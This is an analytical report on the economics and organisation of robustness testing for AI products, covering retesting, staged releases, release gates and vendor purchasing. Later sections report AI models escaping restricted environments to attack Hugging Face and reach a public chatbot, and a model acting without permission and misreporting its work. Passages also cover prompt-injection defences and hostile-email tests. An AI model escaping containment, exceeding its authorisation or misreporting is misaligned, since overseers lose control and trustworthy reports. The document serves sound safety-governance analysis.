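AI could make it much cheaper to find flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) examines Anthropic's account of using its Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities in ordinary software. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If that means 24 to 48 findings, each cost at most about $420 to $830. This excludes checking the findings, removing duplicates and making repairs, for which there are no public figures. Robustness flaws in AI products may also be harder to confirm than software bugs. Even so, if automation cut the price of the test in the worked example from $60,000 to $30,000, the company would come out slightly ahead by testing.

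### Testing again after an update

Retesting after each model update adds to the cost. An update can improve a model on average and still break things that used to work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports this pattern across updates within several model families and finds no single signal that predicted which cases would break. A company therefore can't safely save money by limiting a retest to the few cases that look most at risk.

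The harm from changing models varies. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge how relevant a search result is. With one method, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash gave a regression rate of 2.3%, where a regression means the newer model lost an ability the older one had. Some larger model changes caused severe losses. Behaviour may even change when the version name doesn't. In a small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change by the provider, but ordinary randomness in the model's output could also explain it.

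Buying the full $60,000 test before release and again after each of three updates would cost $240,000, four times what the company in the example expects to lose if it never tests, so few companies would do it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a cheaper routine. The company keeps a small set of important cases, including past failures, and software reruns them whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The company then accepts the update or goes back to the previous version.

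In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager company 1Password, recommends saving attacks and rerunning them, with human experts reviewing only meaningful changes in the results. Most of the cost of a retest is then for computing. But a saved set of attacks becomes less informative over time, as CAISI's tests showed, so the company also has to pay for some new ones.

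Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, extended the Gordon–Loeb model to include this kind of decay. In their version, a company's security declines unless it keeps investing, and each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while. They found that companies do better by adjusting their spending as attacks arrive than by following a fixed plan. For AI products, this would mean keeping some of the testing budget for the weeks after someone publishes a new type of attack.

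### What a fix does to the product

A fix can also make the product worse at its job. Adversarial training, a well-studied defence for image classifiers, adds attack images to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on normal images in 186 defended models. On average, they scored 8 to 29 percentage points below the best undefended models, but that comparison overstates the loss from the defence because the best undefended models often have better designs. Compared with undefended models of identical design, the average loss was 4 to 14 points. Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a 2-point loss as an insurance premium, but that a 10-point loss could make a product unusable.

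How much normal work an agent can still complete depends heavily on the choice of defence. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares defences against prompt injection on 76 tasks. Without a defence, the agent completed 67% of tasks when nobody attacked it. A classifier that screens for injected instructions reduced the success rate of attacks to 8%, but the agent completed only 42% of its normal tasks. Another defence has a model choose the tools that a task needs before the agent starts work. Attacks then succeeded about 7% of the time, and the agent completed 70% of its normal tasks.

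*CT0* (2026) shows a similar contrast between two guards built on AI models. Both guards greatly reduced successful attacks, but one lowered the number of normal tasks completed from 23 of 32 to 13, and the other only to 22. Both experiments are small, but they are enough to show that a company should measure ordinary performance during a retest, since an agent that does nothing would resist every attack.

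A test can be worthless to the company if fixing the flaw would reduce the product's performance too much. In the worked example, a known flaw has a 40% chance of costing the company $500,000, so the company would pay up to $200,000 to remove it. The engineering work costs $50,000. If the fix also reduced the product's $2 million in annual earnings by more than 7.5%, the total cost of the fix would exceed $200,000. The company would then leave the flaw in place even after finding it, so it would have no financial reason to pay for a test. Removing the flaw would still be worth up to $800,000 to society as a whole.

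### What failures have cost, and whether a test would have helped

In 2021 an AI model that estimated house prices cost its owner more than $300 million, according to Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy. Exponent doesn't name the company, but it is clearly describing Zillow, the American property website, which bought and resold houses using its own price estimates. Zillow closed its home-buying business but kept running its website, so Exponent is wrong to say that the error led the company to shut down.

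A robustness test could probably have found part of this problem. Testers could have trained the model on data up to a given date, used it to value houses sold in the following months, and repeated this for periods in which the market changed direction. They would have seen how much the errors grew and whether the model tended to overvalue houses. They could not have told Zillow when the market would next turn. The size of the loss also depended on how many houses the company bought at those prices, which was a business decision.

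The price of a test was hardly an obstacle here. Against a possible loss of $300 million, a $60,000 test pays for itself if it reduces the probability of that loss by 0.02 percentage points. But the test had value only if a bad result would have persuaded executives to buy fewer houses or leave more room for error in their offers.

McDonald's tried an AI system that took spoken orders, and according to Exponent it led to wrong orders, longer waits and public criticism. Testing beforehand would very likely have exposed many of these errors, because the difficult conditions are easy to list and reproduce. Testers could play recorded orders with engine noise, different accents, two people talking at once, or a customer changing their mind. However, the trial was itself a test that revealed the faults before the system reached every restaurant, and the company can refund a wrong order. Earlier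 testing would mainly have saved McDonald's some embarrassment and the cost of a trial that was going badly.

In a survey by the accounting firm EY, 64% of companies with annual turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures, which suggests that losses are common. Help Net Security reported the figure from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which is behind a security standard for AI agents and has an interest in showing that the problem is large. The figure is also hard to use in a calculation. A single $1 million incident would exceed the $840,000 threshold in the worked example, but a company could lose the same amount through twenty small failures in different products, none of which would have justified a test.

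The EY figure also doesn't show how many of the failures a robustness test could have found. The same briefing reports that one in five organisations had a breach linked to employees' unauthorised use of AI tools, which no test of the company's own product would have prevented. A more useful survey would record the loss from each incident, the cause, and whether anyone had tested the product under the conditions in which it failed.

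### When it makes sense to skip the test

Many AI products can do little damage. If an internal tool drafts meeting notes that an employee corrects before sending them, a typical error takes a few minutes to fix. Even if the tool fails often, the company would gain little by paying outsiders to measure exactly how often.

Testing can also come too early. Exponent cites a 2025 S&P Global report finding that companies scrap 46% of AI projects between proof of concept and broad adoption. A company that pays for a full test of every prototype will spend much of that money on products it never releases. It can instead set acceptance criteria early, at little cost, and buy the test once it is fairly sure it will release the product.

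The main alternative to testing is a staged release. The company first gives the product to a small share of its users, monitors the results, and expands the release only if they look good. If something goes wrong, it returns to the previous version. A staged release works well for frequent, visible errors. If a fault affects one conversation in 200, the company should expect about five failures in the first 1,000 conversations, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1%. Real users also have accents, make spelling mistakes and submit badly lit photographs that testers might not have thought of.

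For a staged release, a company needs a previous version of the product that still works and a way to undo anything the new version does before it is withdrawn. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that companies use a fixed version of the underlying model where the provider offers one, monitor performance continuously and set alerts for unusual changes. Without monitoring and alerts, the company may not notice a problem until users complain.

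The worked example can show when a staged launch with monitoring is better than testing. Suppose monitoring costs $10,000, and an incident during the first stage does a tenth of the damage because the product has few users. Once the company notices the problem, it pays $50,000 to fix it. In one version, 70% of the incidents that would happen anyway show up during the first stage, and in the other, 10% do. These figures are also invented, and they leave out any earnings lost through a slower launch.

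| Choice | Company's expected cost | Other people's expected loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full release without a test | $60,000 | $180,000 | $240,000 |
| Test before release | $88,500 | $54,000 | $142,500 |
| Staged release, 70% of incidents show up early | $36,400 | $66,600 | $103,000 |
| Staged release, 10% of incidents show up early | $65,200 | $163,800 | $229,000 |

If most incidents show up early, the staged release costs the company the least and also has the lowest total cost. Skipping the test is then reasonable even for someone who counts everyone's losses equally, although other people lose slightly more than they would with a test. If few incidents show up early, the staged release achieves almost nothing.

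### Harm that a staged release misses

Rare failures can easily go unnoticed in the small first stage of a release. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, the first 1,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of revealing it. After a full release, with a million conversations a month, the company should expect ten failures a month. A test that samples a few hundred ordinary cases would almost certainly miss the fault too. Testers have a better chance of finding it only if they search deliberately, for example by concentrating on unusual cases where a failure would do the most damage.

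Bad lighting and typing errors are about as common among the first 1% of users as among the rest, but attacks may be absent from the first stage because attackers have little reason to bother with a product that hardly anyone uses. A trial without incidents is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist prompt injection. The company would learn more from paying someone to attack the agent.

Monitoring doesn't catch delayed harm in time because the company sees good results while the damage builds up. A model that values houses or approves loans may look accurate for months before the sales fall through or the borrowers stop paying. By then, the company may have expanded the release several times. Some harm also can't be undone. If an email assistant has sent private messages to a stranger, going back to the previous version doesn't retrieve them.

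Monitoring also tends to miss harm to people who aren't users. A customer who gets a wrong answer can complain, but someone whose personal data an agent leaked may never find out which company was responsible. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer sees only a shorter list of candidates. The leak and the wrongful rejection are unlikely to show up in complaints or sales figures, which are the easiest things for a company to monitor.

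Risk tiers are a practical compromise. Wang recommends continuous adversarial testing for agents with access to sensitive data or live business systems, and standard controls with occasional sampling for the rest. Access is a sensible basis for the tiers because a company knows what an agent can reach long before it knows how often the agent fails. But a company that assigns products to tiers according to its own losses will still put some of them too low. In the last row of the table, skipping the test raises the total cost by $86,500 but saves the company $23,300. Dropping the monitoring as well would save the company another $5,200.

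## Who inside the company is responsible for testing

A robustness test can be worth the money for a company even when none of its managers has a reason to buy it. The financial calculation adds up costs and savings across the whole company, but the people who pay for the test are often not the people who fix the problems testers find or deal with customers after an incident.

This can happen with the customer-service agent from the worked example. If an incident would cost the company $1.5 million instead of $500,000, with everything else unchanged, the $60,000 test would have an expected gain of $55,500, so the company should buy it.

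The manager in charge of the agent has different incentives. Suppose they get a $20,000 bonus if the agent launches by the end of the quarter, and repairing a serious flaw would take too long to meet that date. The test has a 21% chance of finding such a flaw, so it costs the manager $4,200 in expected bonus. In return, the chance of an incident falls by 8.4 percentage points, from 12% to 3.6%. The manager comes out ahead only if an incident would cost them personally more than $50,000 ($4,200 divided by 8.4%).

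Dividing the bonus by the 40% chance that an unfixed flaw causes an incident gives the same $50,000 threshold. The quality of the testers doesn't affect it, because the manager loses the bonus and avoids the risk only when the testers find something. If there is a 50% chance that the manager will have left before an incident happens, the threshold doubles to $100,000.

These figures exclude the price of the test, which may come out of the manager's own budget. They also don't account for managers who care about their customers and would pay for a test that does nothing for their bonus. There are many such managers, but a company that depends on them will have well-tested products only where they happen to work.

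### From the business case to the release

The head of customer service might write the business case for the agent, promising to cut costs by a certain date. That person also sets most of the requirements, such as the share of enquiries that the agent should resolve alone. Unless someone from security reads the draft, it probably won't mention hostile emails or set aside money for testing. Anyone who later wants a test has to take the money from something already in the plan.

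The engineers build what the requirements describe. If a test finds a flaw, they have to fix it, perhaps after they have started their next project. Shortly before release, the security team may ask for a test and offer to pay for it. But the team's budget has to cover the whole company, and the team usually can't order the product's engineers to act on the results.

Companies divide these jobs differently, but a common arrangement looks like this:

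| Person | What a launch on time brings them | What a test costs them | What an incident costs them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product manager | Bonus and credit | Possible delay, and the fee if it comes from the product budget | Blame, if still in the job |
| Engineers | Freedom to start the next project | Extra repairs before launch | Urgent repairs after launch |
| Head of security | Very little | Staff time, and the fee if the product team won't pay | Blame and an investigation |
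| Customer support and legal staff | Very little | Almost nothing | Complaints and claims |

Customer support and legal staff would benefit from the test and give up almost nothing for it, but they rarely have a testing budget or a say in the launch date. The head of security has more influence but can be blamed for a visible delay, while nobody notices an incident that the test prevented. In the worked example, 79% of tests find nothing serious, so whoever insists on one will usually have added an expense and delayed the launch with no visible benefit.

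### Mink and colleagues' interviews

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies do so little to protect their models against attack. They advertised the interviews on Upwork, a freelancing platform, as a job paying $89 for 90 minutes. Applicants needed at least a year's experience developing predictive models, or gathering data for them, in a company. The advertisement didn't mention security or privacy, so that it wouldn't mainly attract people already interested in them.

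The 21 participants were 23 to 37 years old and lived on five continents. Most worked on forecasts, recommendations or classification, for example predicting property values or sorting customers' images. One was an acquaintance whom the researchers had interviewed as a pilot.

In each interview, the researchers asked about the participant's training, then their team and current project, then security in general and who was responsible for it. They left attacks on machine learning until last, partly to see whether anyone would bring up security without prompting. Before discussing these attacks, they asked what the participant already knew and then gave a definition, so that everyone answered the remaining questions about the same thing.

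Nearly half the participants had not known about these attacks. Only one had proactively tested a model against them, and nobody monitored a live model for them. The others measured accuracy, relied on ordinary security tests of the surrounding systems, or did no security testing.

Some did try to break their models in simpler ways. One data scientist told colleagues to enter anything they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke the model. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complex sentences. These are basic robustness tests, so the figure of one in 21 covers only tests against attackers. They also show that engineers will look for failures without being told to by management, at least when it takes only an afternoon and needs no budget.

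Responsibility was unclear almost everywhere. One participant said, "There's no person as such, responsible for the security", and only one knew of a dedicated team for attacks on machine learning. When the researchers asked who should put defences in place, several participants named someone else, such as a security programmer, the web developers or the IT department. A few felt responsible themselves, including one who had removed private information from a dataset without being asked.

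A data scientist and manager in banking had never worked on a project with the company's security team and described it as relatively isolated, but assumed it would be the first line of defence against an attack on the models. Mink and colleagues found that some security teams inspected machine-learning systems, but they looked at the infrastructure around the models. Data scientists and security teams can therefore each believe that the other has covered the risk.

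The machine-learning staff were also isolated from one another. Several data scientists didn't know how their data had been collected, and an engineer who supplied data knew little about the models that would use it. This makes it hard to assign responsibility for some attacks. If an attacker plants false records while one team gathers data, the bad predictions appear much later, in a product that another team runs.

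Some participants misunderstood the risk, so they had no reason to ask for a test. An attacker can often find inputs that fool a model just by sending queries and reading the answers. But one participant, who worked for a contractor whose clients could send inputs directly to its models, believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems.

Participants mostly learned what their projects, degrees or employers required, which rarely included attacks on machine learning. Clients and managers set many of the project requirements, and participants doubted that either group knew much about these attacks. Only one participant, who worked for a defence contractor, recalled a task that explicitly covered them, and even there, clients often didn't ask for protection. Another participant had taken security certifications because large clients wanted them, so people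 seem to pay attention to a requirement when business depends on it.

### Deadlines, cost and lost accuracy

Participants gave several reasons why a company might prioritise other work over defences. One said projects were so short that nobody had the time or energy to build them. The defence contractor's data scientist estimated that a company would need three or four expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. An analyst who built financial models said a bank would not accept lower accuracy because errors cost it money. The analyst thought the security staff should adapt, rather than the modellers.

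These answers were about building defences, and a test can cost far less than a team of specialists. But they help explain why nobody buys the test. A team can do little with a bad result if it expects to have no time for repairs and its client won't accept any loss of accuracy. Another participant thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the threat were serious enough. A test could provide evidence of how serious the threat is, so at least some of the resistance comes from not knowing the size of the risk.

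Mink and colleagues wanted to identify obstacles, not measure how common they are. Their sample was varied but not representative, and people on Upwork may differ from other practitioners. For instance, a freelancer may never learn who handles security at a client's company. One in 21 is therefore a poor estimate of the share of teams that test their models.

Only one of the participants had "manager" in their job title. The study is good evidence of how people who build models see the division of work, but it provides little evidence about bonuses or launch targets, which their superiors mostly decide. It was also published in August 2023, and few of the participants' products resembled today's chatbots and agents.

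### What has changed with language models

Companies are probably more aware of testing than they were, since more of them now report red teaming, but there is less evidence that they have settled who is responsible for it. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations already used AI in core business processes. Ten described departments that worked in isolation, ten saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility, and 13 described a rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. Six mentioned a lack of time or resources to test for bias and reduce it.

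The researchers found these people through their own professional networks. None was a machine-learning engineer, and they worked in areas such as cyber security, data analytics and customer support. They complained about isolated teams, as people had in the earlier interviews, so the complaint now comes from outside the engineering department too. Three of the 15 mentioned new AI councils or steering committees, which could settle who is responsible if they have the authority.

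A company that builds on someone else's language model can also pass responsibility to another company, although the model's developer can't test the finished product. Three of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed considered the AI's provider or developer accountable for the system, and ten described having to trust third parties' compliance blindly.

Some companies adopt AI tools without first identifying a need for them. Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, used six interviews and 14 survey responses to study banks and consultancies that use AI to gather and analyse information about attackers. In the "license-first trap" they describe, an institution adopts a tool because a vendor has bundled it with other software, so nobody has an obvious occasion to set requirements for it. They also found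 very little adversarial testing of the AI models, although four of the 14 survey respondents had encountered adversarial risks directly.

Security experts also feel pressure to adopt AI. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) describes interviews with 25 people who had used language models and work in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks on a company. Many wanted to adopt the models despite concerns about reliability, and cited competitive pressure. They widely recommended safeguards such as running a model on the company's own computers, but their organisations rarely had them in place.

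These three studies mainly concern organisations that use AI. *Measuring Agents in Production* is more relevant to teams that build with language models, and it found that many teams rely on user feedback and monitoring. How teams repair their products has probably changed as well. A team that trained its own classifier often had to retrain it and accept lower accuracy, while a team with an email agent can sometimes fix a flaw by removing a permission or requiring human approval. That takes less specialist knowledge but removes a feature, so the decision moves from the data scientist to the product manager responsible for the launch target.

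### A named owner and a budget

Mink and colleagues recommend that companies clearly assign responsibility for these risks. They suggest appointing specialists who understand both security and machine learning, and encouraging enthusiasts within each team to promote the subject. They also cite earlier research into ordinary software to warn that developers may stop thinking about security once they can leave it to an expert.

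The person responsible for testing needs money for a test, access to the product and some power over the launch. Without these, they can be blamed for a failure but can do little to prevent it. A product manager with a launch bonus has reason to test too little, while a head of security who is blamed for every incident has reason to test too much, including low-risk products such as an internal tool that drafts meeting notes. One sensible split is for the product manager to get the test done while someone outside the product team sets the pass mark and accepts the result.

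Testing is easiest to fund when the company approves the product's business case. For an agent that should earn $2 million a year, a $60,000 test is 3% of the first year's earnings. Two weeks before launch, the same $60,000 is an unplanned expense that competes with everything else the team still wants to finish. A budget line for testing works best if the manager can't spend the money on anything else, because then skipping the test doesn't free up money for another feature.

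The plan also needs time for repairs. The manager in the example loses the bonus only because a fix pushes the launch into the next quarter. If the original schedule includes a test and a few weeks for repairs, a bad result no longer costs the manager the bonus. Scheduling this time may affect the decision more than paying for the test, and it costs the company little if the engineers can do other useful work when the testers find nothing.

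When a tool comes bundled with other software, there is no business case for it, so the company has to assign an owner at some other point. It could do this when the IT department turns the tool on, or when someone first connects it to customer data.

### Release gates

Suppose the company pays for the test anyway and it finds a flaw. If the manager fixes the flaw, they are certain to lose the $20,000 bonus. If they launch with it, there is a 40% chance of an incident. Fixing the flaw is better for the manager only if an incident would cost them more than $50,000, which is also the threshold for buying the test, so a manager who wouldn't have bought the test would also launch with the flaw. In practice, a manager who ignored a warning will face more blame than one who never had one. That makes launching with a known flaw less attractive, but it also gives the manager a reason to avoid finding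 out about flaws.

A release gate, which blocks a product's launch until it passes testing, takes the decision whether to test away from the manager. If the manager's bonus depends on the launch, the manager has a reason to test early enough to leave time for repairs, but also a reason to prefer an easy test. Someone else should therefore set the acceptance criterion before any results come in.

For the customer-service agent, the testers could write 40 hostile emails and try each one 25 times. The agent would pass if none of the 1,000 attempts made it send a customer's record to a stranger and it still completed at least 90% of a fixed set of ordinary requests.

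OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's formal safety reviews. Researchers first train and test a model in a restricted environment, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the company offers it to the public. The model needs a safety review before it moves to each new stage. Reviewers evaluate the model and its safeguards, and judge whether together they are sufficient for what the model can do and access. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

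The gates between the first two stages and the last are useful because a model can do harm before any customer sees it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A smaller vendor runs a similar risk if it tests an email agent on a live account, because a successful attack would send real messages.

Part of a review like this depends on judgement. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI says it wants to rely on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk a system poses. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The test with 1,000 hostile emails is much cruder, but its results leave less room for argument the day before a launch.

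Someone also has to make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, OpenAI's leaders could approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. Leaders are well placed to weigh safety against a launch, but they are also responsible for revenue and keeping up with competitors, so the board committee matters most when safety conflicts with those goals. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

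### Matching the review to the risk

A company that puts every product through the same full review will soon face requests for exceptions. Suppose it releases 40 AI products a year. Giving each one a $60,000 test would cost $2.4 million. If four products get the full test, 12 get a $10,000 set of automated attacks and the other 24 get a short checklist, the testing would cost $360,000, and reviewers could spend more time on the four products that could do the most damage.

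OpenAI scales its controls similarly. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI applies its strictest rules for research environments to its Astra models and other work related to cyber attacks. It also expands monitoring for any training or evaluation with tools when the model is at least as capable as its Sol model.

If a product manager assigns the agent's risk tier, they can avoid a test by describing the agent as low-risk, which is hard to dispute. Tiers based on what the agent can access are harder to get around, because someone outside the product team can check its permissions in a few minutes. The company should check the permissions again when the team adds an ability, since an agent that only answered questions at launch may be issuing refunds six months later.

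### Whether gates hold under deadline pressure

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its safety team had found that the model sometimes continued with tasks without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The news came out on 28 September, the day before the company's annual developer conference, which would have been a good occasion to promote the model.

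OpenAI's decision to hold off on releasing a new model involved a trade-off with performance. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work, but that it was less prone than earlier models to giving up on difficult tasks. A manager who wanted to launch could have pointed to that improvement.

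This is good evidence that a company can enforce a gate despite a launch date. It is weaker evidence about gates in general, because the attack on Hugging Face had drawn attention to OpenAI's safety practices and made a careless release more damaging. A vendor with a little-known product may face a contractual deadline and no outside scrutiny.

The month before, OpenAI had paused some training of models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

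OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk didn't increase. The Decoder noted that this version came after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This exception is understandable, since holding back one model does less good if a similar one is already available. But it applies when the pressure to release is greatest, so someone has to judge under that pressure whether overall risk has increased.

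A clear rule can also take too long to work. In August 2026, OpenAI expected its staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation was false. On 20 September, a model in training got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the August rule covered this run, as it probably did, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. They may have needed that time to understand the alert, but stopping a large training run is expensive, so people are likely to hesitate.

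The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, because its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. If the allegations are true, the main problem was that too few people would stop work to follow the rules OpenAI already had.

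Companies will sometimes have a good reason to release a product that has failed its gate, for example if the failure is minor and a late delivery would break a contract. To avoid making this too easy, they could require an executive above the product manager to sign each exception, stating which criterion the product failed, what temporary limits will apply and when the team will finish the repair. For the customer-service agent, that executive would be accepting an expected loss of $600,000 to avoid a $50,000 repair and a delay, and might prefer to launch on time without the feature that causes the problem. Some companies will be reluctant to keep such records in case they end up in court, but without them it is hard to tell how often they make exceptions.

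## What buyers ask of vendors

A vendor that would rather not pay for a robustness test may pay for one anyway if customers won't buy without it, but customers rarely seem to require a test. They mostly ask for documents, and the people who could judge a test tend to get involved in the purchase late, if at all.

### A purchase from start to finish

Suppose a retailer wants to buy the customer-service agent from the earlier examples. Large companies commonly go through the following steps, in roughly this order.

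The retailer starts with a request for proposals, which sets out what it wants and how it will choose a vendor. The head of customer service writes most of it and asks about price, languages and the share of enquiries the agent can resolve alone. If the request mentions robustness, it may only require the product to be "secure and robust", and every vendor will answer that it is. A vendor could fail a more specific requirement, such as leaking no records in 1,000 attempts with hostile emails. The retailer has the most bargaining power at this point because several vendors still hope to win the contract.

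The person writing a buyer's request may not know that robustness testing exists. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) includes a survey of 1,347 business leaders, of whom 94% were familiar with performance testing but only 35% with red teaming. Awareness has probably grown in the two years since.

The retailer then sends vendors on the shortlist a security questionnaire on topics such as encryption, staff access and backups, and one of its security analysts reads the answers. If the questionnaire asks "Do you test for prompt injection?", a vendor can truthfully answer yes if a developer once spent an afternoon trying it. The analyst would learn more by asking which version the testers attacked, how many attempts succeeded and what the vendor changed afterwards. Many buyers don't ask for this detail. Of the 15 professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed, 11 described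 too much reliance on good faith and assumptions, and eight complained of a lack of tools for assessing AI.

The vendor also sends certificates, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines the company's general security controls, or a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. These save every customer from checking the same basic controls, and a purchasing officer with no technical training can see whether the certificates are up to date. But neither requires anyone to test the agent by attacking it. AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, does involve regular adversarial testing.

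Some of the retailer's staff then try the agent in a pilot, after which lawyers negotiate the contract. The lawyers can judge a liability clause but usually not a test report. The head of customer service has probably chosen a vendor by this stage, so if the security team asks for a test and the result is bad, the retailer would have to start again.

The contract comes up for renewal a year later. The retailer looks at the price and how much its staff use the agent, although by then the agent may run on a different model and have new permissions. Renewal is a good time to ask for a test, because the retailer can threaten to leave and has a year of real emails to build test cases from. But it is also less willing to switch, because its staff now depend on the product.

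### Why a successful pilot is weak evidence about attacks

Suppose the agent handles 5,000 enquiries during a six-week pilot and never leaks a record. If those enquiries resemble ordinary use, the retailer can be 95% confident that leaks occur in less than about 0.06% of ordinary enquiries. This result is useful, but the pilot may not have included any hostile emails, in which case it didn't test the agent against attacks.

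A few crude attacks wouldn't help much either, and nobody in the pilot has a reason to write tailored ones like those in CAISI's tests. The staff want the agent to work, so they rephrase the question when it misunderstands them and may correct it if it does something odd.

The agent in the pilot may also be safer than the one the retailer later uses. During the pilot, an employee might approve every refund. Once the retailer is satisfied, it removes the approval step and connects the agent to more systems. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) warns that a purchasing department can approve one configuration while the security team has to manage another. It recommends assessing each product twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer sets it up.

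The retailer could make the pilot much more informative by adding attacks. Its security team or an outside tester would send hostile emails to a copy of the agent with its final permissions but only invented customer records. The best time would be the first week, before staff have spent a month learning the tool and their manager has promised savings.

### Akerlof's argument about hidden quality

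A vendor can't charge more for a robust product unless it can show buyers that the product is robust. The economist George Akerlof described what happens when buyers can't judge quality in a 1970 paper about used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. The seller of a used car knows more about its faults than the buyer can find out, which economists call an information asymmetry. Buyers offer a price that suits a car of average quality, so owners of good cars keep them, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

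The same can happen with AI products. Suppose a robust product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 85 to make, while a fragile one is worth 60 and costs 50. Half the vendors make robust products. Buyers compete with each other, so they pay whatever they expect the product to be worth.

If buyers can't tell the products apart, they offer 80, the average of 100 and 60. Vendors of robust products would lose 5 on each sale, so they leave the market or stop spending money on robustness. Buyers then realise that only fragile products remain and offer 60, which vendors of fragile products still accept.

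Now suppose a test costs 5 and only robust products pass it. A robust vendor spends 90 in total, sells for 100 and makes a profit of 10. The table shows the combined gain to vendors and buyers when there is one robust vendor and one fragile vendor, each with one customer.

| Situation | Products sold | Combined gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers can see the quality | Robust at 100, fragile at 60 | 25 |
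| Buyers can't see the quality | Fragile at 60 | 10 |
| Robust vendors pay 5 for a credible test | Robust at 100, fragile at 60 | 20 |

The result depends on the numbers. If at least 62.5% of vendors made robust products, buyers would offer 85 or more, and the robust vendors could stay in the market without a test. They might still pay for one, because a vendor that passed could charge 100. The test would then mostly move money between vendors, since every product would have sold anyway.

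The test also has to be hard for fragile products to pass. If one in three fragile products passed, a product that passed would be worth only 90 to buyers on average. A robust vendor spends that much on the product and the test, so if any more fragile products passed, robust vendors would leave the market again. A questionnaire that nearly every vendor can complete satisfactorily is therefore useless for telling robust products from fragile ones. A real test has a similar problem if buyers can't judge how good the tester was.

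A vendor with many customers can spread the cost of a test over more sales. If the prices in the example are in thousands of dollars, a robust vendor has $15,000 per customer to spend on testing. It needs at least four customers to cover a $60,000 test, and 12 to bring the cost down to the example's $5,000 per sale. A startup with two customers can't afford the test even if its product is excellent, and it might not know that it is. Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they are selling, but a vendor can spend the full $85,000 and still miss a weakness, so paying for the test is a risk.

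I would put most weight on a different assumption, that buyers themselves benefit from robustness.

Suppose 20 of the robust product's value of 100 comes from protecting people outside the sale, such as the retailer's customers, and the retailer bears none of their losses. The product is then worth only 80 to the retailer but still costs 85 to make, so nobody would buy it at a price that covers the cost, even with a free and perfect test.

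Real markets work better than the example because buyers can learn from each other's experience and vendors have reputations to protect. Akerlof also pointed to guarantees as a remedy, since a seller who knows that a product is good risks little by promising to pay if it isn't.

### The 2026 review of 100 agents

The AI Risk Quadrant gives some idea of how much buyers can find out about a product's defences. Neelou and colleagues scored 100 AI agents in ten classes, including coding agents, browser agents and assistants built into office software. Adversa AI, the security company that leads the project, sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits if buyers worry about the agents' security. Several other organisations also contributed.

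Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes how AI software collected public evidence about each agent, such as vendors' documentation, vulnerability databases and security research, and calculated scores from it. Other AI reviewers checked the scores against the evidence, then people reviewed the problems the AI reviewers flagged and approved the final results. The scores are therefore based on published evidence, not on attacks against the agents. They reflect each agent's default settings, so protections that customers must switch on don't raise them.

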